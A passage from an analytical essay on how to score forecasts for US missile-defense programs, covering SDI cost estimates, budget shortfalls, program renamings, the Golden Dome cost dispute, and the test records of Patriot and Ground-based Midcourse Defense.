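In 1990 Conahan judged that SDIO had prepared the October 1988 estimate appropriately. He also found errors that understated the cost by $2.1 billion, and overly optimistic assumptions that understated it by at least $5 billion more. If these amounts do not overlap, the corrected figure is at least $76.2 billion, slightly above the bottom of the 1987 range. On that reading, much of the reduction in the October estimate holds only in comparison with the most expensive version of the system.

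He questioned the assumptions that the technology would be ready when needed, that contractors would invent much cheaper ways to manufacture it, and that the program would keep to a tight schedule with little or no time for unexpected problems. No one had fully designed, built or tested any part of the system. The estimate included a contingency reserve of $7.6 billion, about 11 percent. Flyvbjerg found that even ordinary British roads needed a 15 percent reserve for an even chance of staying within budget.

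The Defense Department's Cost Analysis Improvement Group, which independently checked such estimates, shared some of these concerns and warned in particular about relying on improved manufacturing methods. The Air Force's space division had priced the Space-Based Interceptor at $14.4 billion, but a similar review group in the Air Force expected weight growth, delays and slower technical progress, so the Air Force had already added $3.3 billion. GAO still thought the official figure was too low, even with this correction for optimism.

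The cost estimates were unsettled. For example, the estimate for the computer and communications network rose from $7.0 billion in June 1987 to $14.6 billion a year later, then fell to $7.3 billion by October 1988. SDIO could explain the decrease, which came mainly from a new concept and a decision to lease the ground network instead of buying it, but Conahan had no explanation for the increase.

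Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Pentagon officials in October 1988 that costs always go down on the charts in the selling stage, but "when we get into the building stage, the costs go up". Conahan told Congress in 1991 that early estimates had traditionally risen as a system developed.

### Rival prices, from $40 billion to $1 trillion

Outside estimates varied far more than SDIO's. In 1982 High Frontier, a group that studied near-term missile defenses, gave the lowest estimate, $40 billion for a modest system made largely from existing hardware. Geran (1987) considered that too low and estimated $115 billion to $120 billion in *Strategic Defense*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported the program.

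Geran estimated the price by adding up the plan's parts: 11,000 orbiting interceptors for about $50 billion, 10,000 ground-based ones for $22.5 billion, 3,000 for the last stage of a warhead's flight for $13.5 billion, and sensors for $32.5 billion. The total of $118.5 billion left out operations and the battle-management computers, and Geran expected the Air Force or NASA to pay most of the cost of a new heavy rocket. The George C. Marshall Institute's figure of $121 billion offers limited confirmation because Geran shared many of its inputs.

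The accuracy of this method depends on its unit prices. Geran allowed about $4.5 million for each orbiting interceptor, including its launch and its share of a carrier satellite. Linhard's figures imply more than $20 million each. At that price, Geran's 11,000 interceptors would have cost at least $220 billion, about four times the $50 billion in the plan.

Critics worked from the top down, estimating the total cost from research spending. The Council on Economic Priorities compared research budgets with final costs in past weapons programs, applied the ratio to SDI, and got $400 billion to $800 billion. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of Defense, used a rule of thumb that a weapon costs ten times its research. He assumed $100 billion of research and got $1 trillion, the number critics repeated most often. Geran objected that the research would cost only about $26 billion, which makes $260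 billion by the same rule, and that SDI was exploring many technologies but would build only a few. The second objection has some merit, but Kahneman and Tversky warned about this kind of argument, in which a planner sets aside the record of past projects because the current one seems special.

Barry Blechman and Victor Utgoff estimated $630 billion to $770 billion for a comprehensive defense. Geran complained that this included $159 billion to $209 billion for operations and $33 billion to $47 billion for upgrading the space shuttle. Without those items, the range is still roughly $440 billion to $510 billion. Most of the remaining gap comes from the number of weapons, which depends on how complete a defense each side had in mind.

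In 1991 SDIO replaced Phase I with a smaller design called GPALS, which it estimated would cost $41 billion. Nobody built any of these systems, so there is no final cost to show which estimate was closest, and the sponsor of a canceled weapon can always claim that the weapon would have come in on budget.

SDIO's estimate can still be scored on how stable it was and how realistic its assumptions were. The estimate was not stable. SDIO gave a range in 1987 because it had not settled the details, so the range should have allowed for changes in design. But its new estimate sixteen months later was below the bottom of that range, and its last estimate was 27 percent below the bottom. One major assumption soon failed, because the rocket that was supposed to cut launch costs by 90 percent was not ready on time. The largest assumption, that better technology and manufacturing would save $14.1 billion,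 was never tested because SDIO replaced the Space-Based Interceptor before anyone could mass-produce it.

### The marginal-cost test

Even an affordable defense might be a bad investment if the Soviet Union could defeat it by adding cheap missiles. Paul Nitze, the arms control adviser to whom Edward Teller had written about the X-ray laser, therefore proposed two conditions for deployment. The defense had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin". The second condition compares how much each side must spend on its next step:

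marginal-cost ratio = extra cost to the defender / extra cost to the attacker,

with the share of targets that survive held constant. Suppose the Soviet Union spends $10 billion on more missiles and the United States has to spend $30 billion to restore the same level of protection. The ratio is 3, and the attacker wins the race. The defense passes only if the ratio is below 1.

Supporters thought it would pass. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued that cheaper computers, sensors and launches helped the defender much more than the attacker, whose missiles were already a mature technology. It also argued that Soviet countermeasures, such as boosters that burn out faster, would require an almost entirely new missile force. As part of its evidence, it claimed that shuttle launches were getting cheaper as the shuttle flew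 more often. But as Air & Space Forces Magazine later pointed out, slow ground preparation limited the shuttle fleet to about a dozen missions a year, against original estimates of 60.

Donohue's *Star Wars* (1994) describes the first detailed attempt to calculate the ratio. He led the work at the research institute RAND between 1984 and 1986 for Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's policy chief. Officials had largely prohibited cost studies of SDI, calling them premature.

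Donohue's team used contractors' engineering data to estimate the cost of two designs, one with only rocket interceptors and one that added space lasers. It simulated Soviet attacks of 4,000 to more than 23,000 warheads against fleets of different sizes and recorded what share of the targets survived. For each level of survival, it plotted the defense's cost against the attacker's cost. The slope of each line is the ratio.

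Analysts had to estimate the cost of Soviet missiles in dollars. Many advocates used the cost of the American MX missile, but that figure spread all the development costs over the only 100 missiles built, which made missiles look expensive and defense cheap by comparison. Donohue instead estimated cost from weight, using the relationship between the two across American missiles. He left out the cost of missiles the Soviet Union had already bought.

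The ratios worsened as the goal rose, from 1.5 for saving 15 percent of the value of the targets to 5.8 for saving 90 percent. The largest deployments cost more than $500 billion in 1985 dollars, which is closer to the critics' totals than to Geran's.

Most of the assumptions favored the defense. The simulated sensors distinguished warheads from decoys perfectly, and the satellites all worked for 15 years. Only about half of the 78 Defense Department spacecraft that the team sampled had lasted five years. The team also left out research costs and any Soviet attack on the satellites. Some assumptions worked against the defense. The model fired only one interceptor at each target in each phase of flight and could not combine interceptors at different altitudes. Donohue thought that on balance the study understated the cost of defense.

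The result was sensitive to manufacturing costs. The team assumed a 90 percent learning curve, in which each doubling of production cuts the unit cost by 10 percent, so the thousandth interceptor costs about 35 percent as much as the first. On a 95 percent curve it costs about 60 percent as much, and the ratio at high levels of protection rises by about half. The Defense Department had rarely achieved a 90 percent curve on anything so complex. Launch costs mattered less, and cutting them from $3,000 to $800 a kilogram lowered the ratio at high levels of protection by only a quarter.

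Only shrinking the interceptor from 400 kilograms to 30, with a 2-kilogram homing warhead, brought the ratio below 1. When the team asked manufacturers about steering systems for payloads of less than 5 kilograms, none wanted to comment. Many people inside and outside SDIO accused RAND of bias. Donohue denied it but admitted that his team might have become more hostile to SDI than it realized while reacting to what it saw as advocates' wild claims.

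SDIO nevertheless moved toward the light interceptor that RAND had identified, and the idea became Brilliant Pebbles. Donohue did not claim credit for it, since several groups were reaching similar conclusions. In 1989, SDIO's chief scientist said engineers had reduced the homing package for the older, carrier-based interceptor to ten pounds (about 4.5 kilograms). That was more than twice the homing package's weight in the only design that had passed the test.

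## Missed dates, short budgets and renamed programs

Every date SDIO announced depended on money that Congress had not yet approved. SDIO's planners assumed they would get the money and that only the pace of engineering would limit them. In May 1991 Conahan told a House subcommittee that this assumption had failed every year. From fiscal 1985 through 1991, Congress gave SDIO 20 to 36 percent less than the administration requested, and 31 percent less on average. SDIO received $20.9 billion in those years, so the administration must have requested roughly $30 billion.

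The gap also widened, from 21 percent in 1985 to 36 percent in 1990 and 1991. Conahan blamed the administration and SDIO for continuing to plan on unrealistic requests. The administration had some reason to request large sums, since it might have received less if it had asked for less, but that did not justify planning on the full amount. If a planner had used only the 1985 gap and taken 21 percent off every later request, the result would have been closer to the actual budget each year than the request was.

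### What SDIO gave up to keep a date

Each year's shortfall forced SDIO to cut projects it had already started and draw up a new plan, which again assumed full funding. It cut some programs more than others, and in fiscal 1987 nearly half of the shortfall fell on beam weapons. Managers dropped alternative technologies and shrank experiments. They also stretched schedules and renegotiated or ended contracts, which added to the cost of the work that survived.

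The largest losses came in fiscal 1991. SDIO canceled STARLAB after spending $600 million on it. STARLAB was an experiment in tracking a target precisely and keeping a weapon pointed at it, which many kinds of beam weapon would need to do. SDIO also cut the free-electron laser back to basic research after spending $1 billion on the project, including $72.4 million for a major test facility. The Army closed its ground-based laser office in January 1991, six months after dedicating that facility, according to The Eagle (2007), the newsletter of the Army's missile defense command.

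SDIO made these cuts to protect funding for the Phase I systems, which the president had announced he would decide whether to develop and deploy by the summer of 1993. That date was already hard to defend, because SDIO had changed the whole design in 1990 by adopting Brilliant Pebbles and did not plan to test the parts of the system together before the president decided. To save time, it planned to overlap stages of development to a degree that Conahan called "extraordinary".

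The administration then postponed the decision on full-scale development to 1995. SDIO had already given up much of its laser work to meet the original deadline.

### GPALS

In his State of the Union address in January 1991, President George H. W. Bush redirected the program toward defending against limited missile strikes from any source. SDIO called the new plan Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, or GPALS. Phase I was supposed to deter a massive Soviet attack by being able to disrupt it, while GPALS was supposed to stop up to about 200 warheads from an accidental or unauthorized launch or an attack by a smaller power.

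The plan had three parts: defenses against shorter-range missiles for troops and allies, ground-based defenses for the United States, and interceptors in orbit. *Costs of Alternative Approaches to SDI* (Mosher and Hall 1992), written for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), listed 750 ground-based interceptors at about half a dozen sites, 40 to 60 tracking satellites and 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles. SDIO priced the plan at $41 billion in fiscal 1988 dollars, or $57 billion in the dollars of the years when it would spend the money.

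The change made sense because the Soviet threat was receding and Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. But it also meant that nobody would find out whether Phase I could have met its date. GAO found that SDIO's spending plan for 1991 through 2005, about $90 billion in 1991 dollars, still included money for a later transition to Phase I.

The dates for GPALS soon slipped as well. In the Missile Defense Act of 1991, Congress told the Pentagon to deploy a first site by 1996, or as soon as technology allowed. By the following spring, SDIO's director was aiming for late 1997 at Grand Forks, North Dakota, with most of the larger system following around 2000. To meet even the 1997 date, SDIO planned to freeze the ground-based interceptor's design at its current stage, leaving out the more advanced technology it had intended to include. It also took money from Brilliant Pebbles,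 which delayed them until a few years after 2000.

Mosher and Hall estimated that the plan would need $7.7 billion in fiscal 1994. The Clinton administration, which took office in January 1993, requested $3.8 billion, so this time the shortfall came from the White House rather than Congress. In May 1993 the Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization (BMDO). GAO reported that he also reduced Brilliant Pebbles from a weapons-buying program to a research program. By then the government had spent more than $30 billion on SDI.

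### Which program became which

To compare a forecast with its result, a reader has to follow the program through its name changes. Two histories help. *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the whole period up to the fielded system. The Eagle's *An Old Concept for a New Era in Missile Defense* (2007) covers the Army's hit-to-kill interceptors.

| Line | Names in order | How firm the link is |
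|---|---|---|
| Organization | SDIO (1984), BMDO (1993), Missile Defense Agency (2002) | Firm: one body under three names. The Golden Dome office (2025) is separate. |
| Goal for defending the United States | Phase I (1987), GPALS (1991), national missile defense (1996), Ground-based Midcourse Defense, or GMD (2002), Golden Dome (2025) | Successive plans with very different jobs. GMD is still in service. |
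| Interceptors in orbit | Space-Based Interceptor (1987), Brilliant Pebbles (1990), Golden Dome prototypes (2025) | Firm until 1993. The new prototypes revive the idea, not the hardware. |
| Ground-launched interceptors that hit warheads above the atmosphere | Homing Overlay Experiment, ERIS, Ground-Based Interceptor, the interceptor in GMD | Firm: CSIS and The Eagle agree. |
| Ground-launched interceptors that can hit warheads inside the atmosphere | HEDI, Endo-Exoatmospheric Interceptor (E2I), THAAD | HEDI to E2I is probable. CSIS traces some THAAD technology to HEDI. |
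| Short-range hit-to-kill interceptors | FLAGE, ERINT, the PAC-3 missile for the Patriot system | Firm, according to The Eagle. |
| Satellites that detect launches | Boost Surveillance and Tracking System, then an Air Force early-warning project | Firm: SDIO handed the project over. |
| Satellites that track warheads | Space Surveillance and Tracking System, Brilliant Eyes, SBIRS-Low, Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor | Firm as far as Brilliant Eyes. The later satellites have a similar job. |

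Conahan's testimony contradicts this table on two interceptors. He listed ERIS as "now called" the E2I and HEDI as now called the Ground-Based Interceptor, apparently swapping them. ERIS was meant to work only outside the atmosphere, and Mosher and Hall described the Ground-Based Interceptor the same way. HEDI was for use inside the atmosphere, where only the E2I could follow a warhead. The Army's own list of programs it moved to a new office in 1992 has "ERIS/Ground Based Interceptor" as one item and HEDI as another. The error affects scoring, because a reader who trusted it would credit the $644 million spent on HEDI to the interceptor the United States eventually fielded, and would conclude that the $687 million spent on ERIS led to no fielded interceptor.

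Even when a scorer correctly traces how one program became the next, the result depends on which plan they measure against. Phase I included about 1,000 ground-based interceptors in the version that CSIS describes. GPALS had 750, with the first 100 due in 1997. In 1996 the Clinton administration adopted a "3+3" plan, with three years of development followed by three years to deploy if the technology was ready, which could have put 20 interceptors at one site by 2003. The first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004. That was about a year late by the 1996 plan. Against the 1997 date in the 1992 plan, the program was about seven years late and far smaller. SDI led to a working line of hardware, but nobody built what it promised.

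### A rule for forecasts that change

A scorer should start from the sponsor's earliest public statement of capability, date and cost, and write down any conditions that the sponsor attached at the time. The forecast can then earn one of three verdicts:

- **Met on the original terms.** The sponsor delivered what it first described, when it said it would and at about the price it gave.
- **Met on revised terms.** The sponsor delivered, but only after changing the capability, the date or the cost. The scorer records how far each one moved.
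- **Not scorable.** A condition that the sponsor had stated in advance, such as full funding, failed.

A forecast that earns none of these is a miss.

The "not scorable" verdict is easy to abuse, so it needs two limits. A sponsor cannot add a condition after the trouble starts, and a sponsor who repeats a forecast after its condition has failed has dropped that condition. The funding assumption can also be scored separately. SDIO planned on full funding seven times and was wrong each time, whatever the merits of its engineering.

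The Fletcher panel forecast a decision on Phase I in the early 1990s, conditional on full funding. Full funding never came, so that forecast can't be scored. But in 1990, after years of short budgets, SDIO was still planning for a decision in 1993. By then it knew how much money it was likely to get, so this later forecast was a miss.

The improved Patriot did better, meeting its forecast on revised terms about six years late. In 1992 the administration planned a better version of the Patriot, the antimissile system the Army had used in the Gulf War, and expected to field it in the mid-1990s. The Army chose the hit-to-kill ERINT missile for the new version in 1994 and began fielding it as PAC-3 in 2001. Mosher and Hall's account of the plan did not specify how much better the new Patriot had to be, so a generous scorer could count smaller, earlier upgrades and call it on time.

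The forecasts for Brilliant Pebbles cannot be scored. SDIO forecast that switching to these interceptors would cut the price of Phase I by almost $14 billion, and it planned to deploy them after 2000. A new administration with different priorities then withdrew the money, so it would be unfair to count the program as a technical failure. Supporters also cannot cite it as a cheap weapon that politicians threw away, because nobody found out what it would have cost.

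None of the three was met on its original terms.

### Golden Dome

The same questions apply to a current program. On January 27, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defense of the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", including Russia and China. The order also required interceptors in orbit. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) consider the idea more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles.

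On May 20, 2025, Trump said that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years, before he left office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). In March 2026 General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs the program, raised the price to $185 billion. The increase is an addition to the program rather than an overrun, because the extra $10 billion would pay for space sensors that, according to Via Satellite's *What Will the Golden Dome Cost?* (2026), were not originally part of Golden Dome.

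The Pentagon now expects to finish Golden Dome in 2035, seven years later than first planned, according to MeriTalk. Officials still promise a first version by the summer of 2028, but they now describe it differently. In May 2026 Guetlein said that the 2028 system would be operational and would protect "the entire homeland, not just pieces and parts of it". In September he described a first stage that would connect existing systems and give priority to defense against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) contrasts this with the much broader 2025 order. Newer technology, including beam weapons, would come in the second stage, by 2035. Anyone who checked only the 2028 date would think the program was on schedule.

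### The argument over $1.2 trillion

On May 12, 2026, CBO put the 20-year cost of a system broadly consistent with Trump's order, including development and operations, at about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. The Pentagon had not published its design, so CBO based its estimate on a plausible "notional" one. Interceptors in orbit account for about 60 percent of the cost.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that CBO assumed 7,800 armed satellites, enough to engage ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time, and three further layers of interceptors on the ground. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, so the Pentagon would have to replace almost 1,600 a year. At that price, the first set alone would cost about $172 billion, nearly all of Guetlein's budget. CBO expected a full-scale Russian or Chinese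 attack to overwhelm even this defense.

Guetlein replied that CBO was "not estimating what we're building". In Breaking Defense's *CBO's $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026), he complained that CBO's analysts take the cost of old systems and "just multiply that forward" by the size of the country. Those systems need many operators and were designed to protect small areas overseas. He said that defending the homeland required a different design, and that CBO had ignored 20 years of progress when it priced orbiting interceptors.

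David Mosher, who wrote CBO's 1992 paper on GPALS and now directs its national security analysis, answered that his office had priced the president's order, not the Pentagon's plan. CBO could hardly have priced the plan without a briefing, and Mosher said in August 2026 that the Golden Dome office had turned down its requests for one (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief*, 2026). CBO got its first briefing in September, five days before a Senate hearing (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026).

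Accounting explains some of the gap. Guetlein's $185 billion covers about ten years and CBO's $1.2 trillion covers twenty, so a fairer comparison is about $18.5 billion a year against $60 billion. Other parts of the defense budget may pay for some of the interceptors. CBO concluded that the Pentagon must be planning a more limited system, relying on money from elsewhere, or both.

Guetlein has a point about the uncertainty. CBO estimated the cost of the orbiting interceptors alone at $161 billion to $542 billion in May 2025, and at $743 billion a year later. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors in orbit.

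Launch costs have also fallen, which Guetlein's argument requires. SDIO once hoped to cut them from $3,000 a pound to $300, or from about $6,600 a kilogram to $660, in 1980s dollars. Stein and colleagues put the list price of a SpaceX Falcon 9 launch at about $4,200 a kilogram in 2026, and SpaceX's own cost at perhaps $857. After inflation, that cost is below SDIO's target. SpaceX, a private company, fulfilled the forecast about three decades late.

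Other assumptions from the 1980s look worse. An orbiting interceptor can reach only the missiles that are close enough when they launch, so

reach = interceptor speed × (time before the missile releases its warheads − time to detect the launch and decide).

In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, both of whom had defended SDI's beam weapons, assumed that a defense would have 600 seconds to intercept a Soviet SS-18 missile. Stein and colleagues calculated from data on a Russian space rocket built from the same missile that its engines burn for only about 245 to 264 seconds. Even with another 100 seconds for the missile to release most of its warheads, the defense has about 360 seconds. If an interceptor flies at 6 kilometers a second and the defender takes 30 seconds to react, the shorter time cuts the interceptor's reach from 3,420 kilometers to 1,980. The area each interceptor covers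 falls with the square of its reach, so the defense needs about three times as many satellites. At 4 kilometers a second, the speed Stein and colleagues think most feasible, it needs almost seven times the original number.

Guetlein admits that nobody has shown that orbiting interceptors are affordable in large numbers. He told Congress in April 2026 that if they are not, "we will not produce it because we have other options", according to DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades*. This is a sensible way to manage a budget, but it makes the $185 billion forecast very hard to exceed, because the Pentagon can respond to rising costs by dropping the interceptors, which are the most expensive part of the system and which the president's order required.

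### Golden Dome's money

Congress gave Golden Dome $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $17.5 billion, all but $398 million of it through reconciliation. In September John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, indicated that the reconciliation money was unlikely to come. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which makes it even less likely.

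In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead. That would bring the total to about $9.8 billion, 44 percent below the request. SDI's largest shortfall was 36 percent. The bill is a draft, so the final figure could be higher or lower.

Program officials have given different impressions of how much this matters. In August, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritized its funding (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). Congress then failed to agree on a budget and passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that limits new spending. On November 16 Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said she was "not concerned" about the stopgap because the program had already committed all its money to contracts. Yet the White House has asked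 Congress to let Golden Dome spend $5 billion more under the stopgap, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

The May 2025 forecast will probably prove wrong, since the program's managers now expect to finish in 2035. In SpacePolicyOnline's account, Trump attached no funding condition to it, so Guetlein's warning 15 months later cannot excuse it. The newer forecasts, of a limited system in 2028 and a complete one in 2035 for $185 billion, are still open. They depend on funding, and if Congress withholds the money, it may be impossible to score them.

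Some evidence will come earlier. Twelve companies are competing to build the orbiting interceptors, and the Space Force pays them for passing tests. In August Guetlein announced that all twelve had passed the first of four stages, which was ground-based. Flight tests start in 2027, and each company that passes that stage will receive $126 million.

The Senate committee also wants an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and an updated one from Guetlein with his next budget request, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). These estimates would give outsiders a baseline, but the same bill would abolish Golden Dome's separate budget lines and move the money into two existing ones, which could make it harder to see what the program costs.

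## What the tests showed and what was fielded

A successful test is better evidence than a sponsor's forecast, but how much better depends on how closely the test resembled an attack and on who judged the result. In missile defense, the sponsors usually ran the tests and announced the results.

### The first hit-to-kill intercept

Until the 1980s every American missile-defense interceptor used a nuclear warhead, because none could steer accurately enough to do without one. The Army began the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1977, six years before Reagan's speech, to test whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead by colliding with it. According to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), a rocket lifted a 2,600-pound kill vehicle above the atmosphere, where an infrared sensor searched for the target's heat. Just before impact the vehicle opened a net of metal spokes 13 feet across.

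The first three interceptors missed. On June 10, 1984, the fourth struck a mock warhead launched from California, at a combined speed of more than four miles a second.

In the early 1990s The New York Times reported that the Army had rigged a missile-defense test. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the accusation was wrong about the fourth flight, in which the interceptor found the target with its own sensor and destroyed it by colliding with it. But the Defense Department had planned to deceive the Soviet Union on the first two flights by making a near miss look like a hit. The plan did not affect the results of those flights, and the department dropped it before the third. The department never told Congress about the plan.

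GAO also found that the department had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see and had not told Congress about that either. GAO considered the change reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work, and it concluded that the Army had not misrepresented the test. That judgment is fair for an experiment meant to show that a collision was possible. But a member of Congress who heard only that the interceptor had hit its target would have overestimated the sensor. The Eagle quotes GAO's finding that a radar beacon on the target could not have rigged the test, but leaves out the deception plan and the enhanced target.

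### Patriot in the Gulf War

Engineers designed the Army's Patriot system to shoot down aircraft and upgraded it in the 1980s to protect small areas from short-range missiles. The version sent to the Gulf War in 1991, PAC-2, exploded near its target and sprayed it with fragments instead of using hit-to-kill. According to the Army, PAC-2 had succeeded in all its engineering tests against missiles (Hildreth, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Congressional Research Service, 1992).

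Iraq fired 81 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and television showed Patriots exploding in the sky near them. On February 15, 1991, President Bush told workers at the Raytheon plant that built Patriot, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) compared that claim with the Army's later ones. The claimed number of intercepts fell with each review, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill in very few cases.

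| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted |
| After the war | Testimony to Congress | 96 percent |
| December 1991 | Army | Success against more than 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 percent in Israel |
| April 1992 | Army | 70 percent hit in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel; high confidence of a destroyed warhead in 25 percent of engagements |
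| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements, weaker evidence in another 16 percent |

The Army also changed what it counted. Its earlier assessment had scored a "warhead kill" if the Scud's warhead exploded, burned or became a dud, and a "mission kill" if the Scud went off course and did no significant damage. The April 1992 percentages for Saudi Arabia and Israel counted Scuds that Patriot had hit, though not necessarily destroyed.

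Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position. It could not detect whether the fragments had done any damage or whether the target was a warhead. The Scuds tended to break apart as they fell, and *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, estimated that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched were fired at debris or false targets. The fuse could also go off at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still record a probable kill.

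The Army treated a lack of reported ground damage as evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead, but some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were also duds. One engineer gathered the ground evidence in Saudi Arabia in 24 days, reaching each site days or weeks after the impact, often after troops had filled the crater. The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which crews sometimes reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet told GAO that he had never intended it as an analysis of Patriot's performance.

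Staff from the Patriot program office, related Army offices and Raytheon did the scoring. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992. Outside estimates were much lower. Hildreth found sufficiently credible evidence for only one of the warhead kills the Army claimed. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defense analyst, testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with destroying one warhead and perhaps partially damaging two more.

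Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied videotape of about 25 Patriot attempts to intercept Scuds and concluded that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of meters. Fragments spread out as they travel, so a Patriot that explodes 100 meters from a Scud is about a hundred times less likely to damage it than one that explodes 10 meters away.

Two experts defended Patriot at the same hearing. Peter Zimmerman of CSIS argued that video makes hits look like misses, because a Scud travels 35 meters between frames, so the explosion seems to come late. The effect is real, but it seems too small to account for misses of hundreds of meters. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organization MITRE, argued more convincingly that dozens of Scuds, each carrying 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, had fallen on inhabited areas without the destruction that so many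 explosions should have caused. Patriot could explain that, but so could badly built Scuds that broke up and failed to explode.

GAO's 9 percent is therefore a minimum, not an estimate of Patriot's success rate. It counts only engagements with strong evidence that Patriot worked, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. General Jay Garner defended the Army by saying it had collected the best data it could in a war. This excuses the poor data but not the confident announcements. Hildreth wrote that Patriot's apparent success also helped justify more money for SDI and plans for a limited defense of the United States.

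### Software that nobody could test realistically

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery there had failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software fault. The computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored a slightly rounded value for one tenth, so its timing error grew as it ran. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the error was about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the Scud 687 meters from the right place. The designers had expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours at a time. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

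David Parnas, a computer scientist and longtime US Navy adviser, had warned about software in missile defense six years earlier. He resigned in June 1985 from an SDIO panel on battle-management computing and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

Parnas argued that tests reveal less about software than about other engineered products. If a bridge holds a 10-ton truck and a 30-ton truck, engineers can safely assume that it will hold a 20-ton one. Software does not allow this inference, because changing a single digit of the input can send the program down an untested path. Large programs have too many paths to test them all, so they become reliable through use, as people run them, find the faults and fix them.

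A missile defense would get no such period of use. Its software would have to recognize warheads and decoys whose features the Soviet Union could hide until the day of the attack. It would have to run on whatever computers and sensors had survived, and the battle would end before anyone could correct a mistake. The only fully realistic test would be a nuclear war. Parnas argued that even if the software might work, nobody could have good reason to trust it, so the United States would never dare to give up its nuclear missiles the way Reagan hoped it would.

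The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, replied that the software was feasible if SDIO designed the whole defense around it. Small groups of satellites would fight almost independently, so engineers could test each part and a fault in one would not spread to the others. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a famously difficult IBM operating system project, also thought engineers could build the software. Other supporters said a defense could tolerate errors, as the telephone network does. Parnas answered that smaller programs would still face unknown targets and lack a realistic test. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed with him, and saw a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

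The error at Dhahran supports Parnas's argument, because it appeared only when soldiers used the system in a way the designers had not expected. But programmers fixed it, and Patriot has improved with decades of use. The replies to Parnas are also stronger for some goals than for others. Software with a few serious faults might be good enough to weaken a Soviet attack, the purpose of Phase I, but not to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

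### The GMD intercept record

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system the United States has deployed to defend its mainland against long-range missiles. The American Physical Society counted 11 successes in 20 intercept tests since 1999. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) left out the early tests, which did not use the fielded design, and counted five successes in eight tests from 2007 to 2019. The oldest type of kill vehicle hit its target in two of three tests, the second in one of three, and the newest in both of its tests. In December 2023 an interceptor hit an intermediate-range target launched from a C-17 cargo plane over the Pacific, according to the defense publisher Janes. Adding that test to GAO's count gives six successes in nine tests.

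Twenty tests are too few to establish how reliable the system is. Even if all of them had been independent trials of the same weapon, 11 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent. The tests did not all use the same weapon, and their conditions were easier than those of an attack.

In the first successful test, in 1999, the interceptor relied on data from the test range instead of the defense's own sensors, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background because the testers chose the time of day. Only two of the 20 tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. The first was in 2017, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Successfully Conducts First Test of GBI Against ICBM-Style Target*. The second, in 2019, was also the first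 to fire two interceptors at one target. The leading interceptor destroyed the mock warhead and the other hit one of the remaining objects, as planned. The system has never faced several attacking missiles at once.

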